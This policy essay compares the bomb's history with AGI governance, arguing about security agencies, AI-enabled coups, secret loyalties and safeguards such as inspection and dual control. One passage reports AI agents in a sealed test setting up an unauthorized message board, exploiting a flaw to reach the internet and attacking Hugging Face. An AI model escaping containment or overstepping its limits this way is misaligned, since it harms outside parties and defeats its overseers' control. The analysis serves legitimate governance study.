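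Nobody outside China's leadership can rule out a secret AGI program. China's 1956 science plan did not mention the atomic bomb its leaders had already decided to build.

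## Where the comparison between the bomb and AGI holds and where it fails

No government has announced that a security service will build AGI, so arguments about whether one should do so rely heavily on the history of the bomb. The case against it has three premises:

- Whoever controls the project will have decisive power, enough to overrule everyone else in the country.
- A security service already has secrecy and force.
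- Nobody outside the service could check what it did with the combination.

If all of them are true, the service, or the person who commands it, could take over the state for good.

### Decisive power

The bomb did not give its managers power over their own governments. Officers arrested Beria in an afternoon, and Hussein Kamel was helpless once he had lost Saddam's favor. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but a man who controlled one still needed thousands of people to arrest rivals, guard ministries and read colleagues' mail.

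AGI might itself do many of the jobs that people must do to seize a state. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, and that AI systems could replace them. Leaders could staff the army and the civil service with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could train a secret loyalty into systems that others then use. Or a few people could keep for themselves the only systems able to plan a coup or break into an opponent's networks.

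A company could do this too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their firm's next model and begin to use it for their own ends. Keeping AGI away from the security services would therefore not remove the danger, though a company would start without police or soldiers.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, accepts that a project whose AI had taken over its research might pull far ahead of everyone else, but argues that rules could reduce this risk to a very low level. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains its systems, and the leader could be required to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. So the premise holds only if one project gets far ahead and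 keeps its best systems to itself, as a secret government project would tend to do.

### Secrecy, force and outside checks

Beria's ministry in the spring of 1953 had both secrecy and force, as did Kamel's organizations and Pakistan's army. American agencies combine the two less fully. The NSA intercepts communications but can't arrest anyone, while the FBI can. But both answer to the President, and Forethought points out that there is only one President. The fewer AGI projects there are, the more closely each will work with the White House, and the less independent the project and the government will be of each other. In the United States, then, it is the executive branch as a whole that has both secrecy and force. Putting AGI in the Energy Department instead of the NSA would help less than it seems, since the energy secretary also answers to the President. The civilian commission of 1947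 was a stronger check because a congressional committee also had a right to know what it was doing.

The historical record mostly supports the critics on outside checks. Nobody outside the Soviet leadership could question Beria, and no civilian in Pakistan was in a position to catch A. Q. Khan. American outsiders uncovered the illegal programs, but only after 4 to 30 years. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that a new AI capability typically exists for three to nine months before its developer announces it. If an overseer took even four years to notice a problem, the AI systems under investigation would be long out of date.

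Rival developers are a faster check. They have the expertise to notice malpractice and a commercial reason to expose it. A single project could write checks into its charter, but Forethought warns that these would be easier to drop than competition, because they would depend on policy and the project could survive without them. Forethought has not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a centralized project from ignoring the rules once it had huge power.

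Their best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad", though they call this very uncertain and think that how well projects are designed matters more than how many there are. The guess depends on contestable assumptions, including that the government could protect several companies from spies, which they say is outside their expertise, and that the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control is below 10%. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept much more concentrated power to reduce racing between companies.

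But it isn't clear that centralizing would reduce racing overall, since China might respond by speeding up. Stalin similarly signed the decrees for a Soviet hydrogen bomb soon after Truman announced the American one.

### The case for the agencies

The best reason to involve security agencies is to prevent theft. A stolen AGI would be almost as useful to the thief as to its owner, and the likely thieves include foreign intelligence services that bribe staff, blackmail them and tamper with equipment. American agencies know these methods from using them, can look into an employee's foreign contacts more deeply than a company can, and may learn from their own spies what a rival plans to steal.

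Forethought accepts much of this. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money, and access to the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to infiltrate than the separate companies did. Forethought concludes that centralizing would be more likely to keep the weights from smaller groups than from China, which has great resources and the strongest motive. Keeping them from smaller groups would still be a large benefit if stolen models could help terrorists make biological weapons. The thefts from the NSA and the CIA show that the agencies' protection is imperfect, but AI companies have no better record against the same opponents.

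But most of this protection doesn't require the agencies to run the project. The NSA can already help companies that ask. If the companies refuse measures that slow them down, Congress could make those measures compulsory and leave the models with the companies.

The argument from democracy concerns who gives the orders. Gibbons, who criticizes most uses of the nuclear analogy, thinks it rightly draws attention to the danger of giving single individuals enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few companies decide when to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the vice president and cabinet can remove him if he is unfit, and officers can refuse an illegal order. Company heads answer to investors, and Gibbons sees few consequences when they stray from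 their stated missions. She wants oversight and regulation that apply to everyone involved.

Her argument is a good reason for public authority over AI companies but a weaker one for a secret public project. Impeachment is slow and requires Congress to know what happened. Officers can block an order at once by refusing it, but only while orders go to people. If AI systems did the officers' work, a president would no longer need the officers' consent.

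Kokotajlo adds that even company leaders with bad intentions would want to bring the White House in early. A president who was already in on the secret would probably treat a whistleblower as a traitor, and he could not judge for himself whether the system was safe.

### Copies

Someone can copy an AI model's weights without removing anything, whereas a stolen warhead would be missing from its depot. According to Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, a Romanian summary of a Foreign Affairs analysis, nuclear materials are far easier for governments to track and account for than the components of an AI system.

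Model weights can be copied, which makes good protection more urgent and so helps the case for the agencies, but it also limits what custody can achieve. A Chinese inspection unit can count the warheads in its tunnels, but no inventory would reveal that an officer had kept a second copy of a model. *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Maness, 2026) recommends that AI developers adopt two nuclear practices, dual control, so that nobody can act alone, and audit trails that record who did what. The risk of copying makes the audit trail more important for AI than for warheads. The large data centers that run advanced AI are easier to count and guard than the weights, so controlling them is closer to holding the warheads.

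### Watching a population

Khrushchev and Malenkov were afraid to talk in Malenkov's home in 1953, though nobody was listening there. Police forces have never been able to listen everywhere, partly because people had to listen to the recordings. AI can do that work cheaply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that governments already use AI for video surveillance and that researchers are testing it for lie detection.

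The same paper argues that AI could also free rulers from depending on supporters who may change their minds. Beria's guards and troops did nothing to save him, and Stalin's closest colleagues turned against his policies within weeks of his death. By keeping copies of an AI system whose loyalty did not change, a ruler could preserve a regime after its founders were gone.

The difference that counts most heavily against putting a security service in charge is that AGI, unlike the bomb, would improve the surveillance the service already does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that better surveillance could also catch terrorists or people plotting a coup. But if the security service ran the AGI project, the people watching for plots would be the same people who might plot a coup.

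### Customers and employees

Only governments buy atomic bombs, but AI companies sell their models to the public. Gibbons observes that this business depends on spreading the product quickly and widely, so companies don't guard their models as armies guard warheads. This is an argument for state control, at least of the most dangerous models.

In other ways, the market provides reasons to keep AI outside the state. Customers find out what the models can do and report their faults, and sales pay for research that would otherwise need government money. Forethought thinks a single project would have much less reason to sell access, leaving everyone else far weaker than the project. It also denies that a monopoly is inevitable. Rising training costs will push some developers out, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make money.

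AI companies' employees can leave and join a competitor. An agency that tried to hold American researchers as the Soviet Union held its physicists would have trouble recruiting them. But people who leave take knowledge of the methods with them, so a free labor market makes secrets harder to keep.

### Tests and training runs

American monitors could detect Soviet bomb tests, but an AI training run produces no explosion to detect. Satellites can show a large data center, but not what its computers are doing. A secret project could therefore succeed without any outsider having independent evidence of it. According to the analysis that Digi24 summarizes, AI has also had no Hiroshima to make its dangers undeniable, and incidents so far are unlikely to create lasting political pressure for oversight.

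Kokotajlo makes the fullest argument against such a project. He expects that only a few dozen people would check whether the newest systems could be trusted, and that a similar number of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and a few colleagues settled the matter with calculations. Kokotajlo expects disputes over AGI to have equally high stakes but to involve fewer calculations and more guesswork, because nobody knows laws of cognition comparable to the laws of physics. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them could leak.

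He used to think that openness would make the race between developers worse. He now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China would find out anyway, as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project. He still wants to keep the weights secret, but he proposes that developers publish what their internal systems can do, explain to the public why they believe the systems are safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally.

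Kokotajlo admits that this would give some dangerous people information sooner. One reader replied to his post with a harder objection, that power belongs to whoever chooses the system's goals, and telling the public about those goals gives it no say in the choice. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, though with more people arguing about them. His proposals would therefore be better at catching mistakes than at stopping someone who intended to seize power.

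Because AI training is invisible, a government can't easily confirm that a rival has paused it, which also makes treaties harder. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent and more difficult than creating international frameworks.

### Systems that act on their own

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, in an environment meant to be sealed. According to Gibbons, the agents set up an unauthorized message board, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided into teams. The designers of their task had thought it was impossible. To complete it, the agents used a weakness in the system to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the information they needed.

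Nuclear weapons do not try to escape, and Gibbons reasonably concludes that they are much easier to control than AI. Agencies that are good at isolating networks could help contain AI agents, but secrecy would make an escape more dangerous. A private company can speak publicly about an attack, while an intelligence agency could classify the whole episode. If the agency's AI agents broke into a foreign company, that company's government would naturally take the break-in for a deliberate attack.

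### Experts who can be replaced

Beria could threaten his physicists but not replace them, which gave them some leverage. They kept control of the technical choices and could protect colleagues such as Lev Altshuler. But they had no say over policy, including the prison labor and the purpose of the weapons. Kapitsa, who asked for scientists to have real authority, lost his institute.

Kamel had the same difficulty in Iraq, where he never carried out his threat to jail scientists who caused delays.

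Such protection can end when the state no longer needs the scientist. Groves cleared Oppenheimer in 1943 because the project could not do without him. In 1954, when the United States had plenty of bombs and people who could build them, the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his clearance, partly because of conduct that Groves's officers had already investigated. The persecution at Factory 221 also came after China's hydrogen bomb worked, but it is weaker evidence because the Cultural Revolution attacked useful people in many places.

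American AI researchers have more leverage than Beria's physicists did, because they can also quit and speak in public. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Maven, a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. It also dropped Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after the plan leaked and many employees objected. Kokotajlo thinks an AGI project would be easier to hide than either, because AI would do more of the work and fewer people would have to know.

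How long researchers keep this leverage depends on how soon AI can do their work. Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that someone will train AGI before the end of the decade, though that date could be badly wrong. He expects its developers to keep the AGI secret while they use it to automate their own research.

The share of research done by AI is also a poor guide to how much leverage the researchers still have. The Soviet project had more than 600,000 workers in 1951, and the people Beria could not replace were a tiny fraction of them. If AI did 90% of a laboratory's research, the people doing the last tenth might become more valuable, because nobody else could check the results or choose what to try next. Fewer and fewer people would then hold leverage before it disappeared, and a security service would find it easier to watch, reward or frighten twenty people than two thousand.

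Researchers would have no leverage once a project could continue at about the same speed without any of them. If Kokotajlo is right about secrecy, outsiders might not learn for months that a project had reached that point. New controls also take time to set up. The American bomb did not pass from the Army to a civilian commission until almost seventeen months after Hiroshima. A government that relied on researchers to object to abuses might lose that check before it had built another.

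A security service would gain more than a company from AI that did the research. In the Soviet project, the scarce knowledge was in the physicists' heads, and Beria had to bargain for it. Once AI did the research, the scarce things would be the model weights and the computers. The service would be guarding both, and would still have them if a researcher resigned in protest.

AI systems could in principle take over the duty of refusing, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, if developers trained them to follow the law and reject orders that would help someone seize power. It is uncertain whether anyone could verify this training. Kokotajlo lists how to train the systems among the decisions a tiny group would make in secret. That group would have to decide whether a system should warn the public if the people in charge stopped serving the public, and whether it should side with a company or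 the government if the two were in conflict. An intelligence agency is unlikely to want a system that might inform on it.

### Separating the powers

These differences do not rule out a role for security agencies, but they suggest that an agency that guards AGI should not also build it, decide how to use it and judge whether it is safe. Some safeguards that would keep these powers separate have nuclear precedents.

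| Safeguard | What it would mean for AI | Nearest precedent | Where the precedent falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate building from custody | Companies or a civilian laboratory train the models, and another body guards the weights and computers | China's missile brigades do not store the warheads | Builders have to run a model to improve it, so they can't hand it over completely |
| Require two people to act | Nobody can copy the weights or use an unrestricted model alone | American rules for handling nuclear weapons | The President can still order a launch alone |
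| Separate inspection from the project | Inspectors test the models on their own machines and report to Congress | Congress's joint atomic energy committee, and UN inspectors in Iraq | The committee relied on what officials told it, and Iraq hid records for years |
| Publish a general account | The public learns what the systems can do, but not how to copy them | The Smyth Report, which the Army released in August 1945 | It came out after the bombs had fallen |
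| Share nearly the best models | Several companies can adapt and sell them | Soviet aid to China's bomb program in the late 1950s | It went to one allied government, and Moscow ended it in 1960 |
| Check for secret loyalties | Outside experts examine how developers trained a model | None, though agencies vet people | Researchers can't yet reliably read a model's goals |

Forethought suggests a single project that would combine several of these. The project would be limited to the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Alternatively, several companies could keep building, but would need approval from a central body before training a much more capable system.

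Inspection matters most, because without it nobody could tell whether the project was obeying the other rules. It is also the safeguard a security service would be best placed to resist, as the CIA did when it searched a drive that Senate staff were using. Inspectors would need their own computers, their own technical staff, and a legal right to tell Congress what they found.

Congress would have to decide who controls AGI sooner than it did with the bomb. It argued for a year after Hiroshima before taking the bomb away from the Army in 1946. It could wait because the bomb gave Groves no power over Congress. If AGI did give its controllers that kind of power, a law passed a year afterward might come too late to take it from them.
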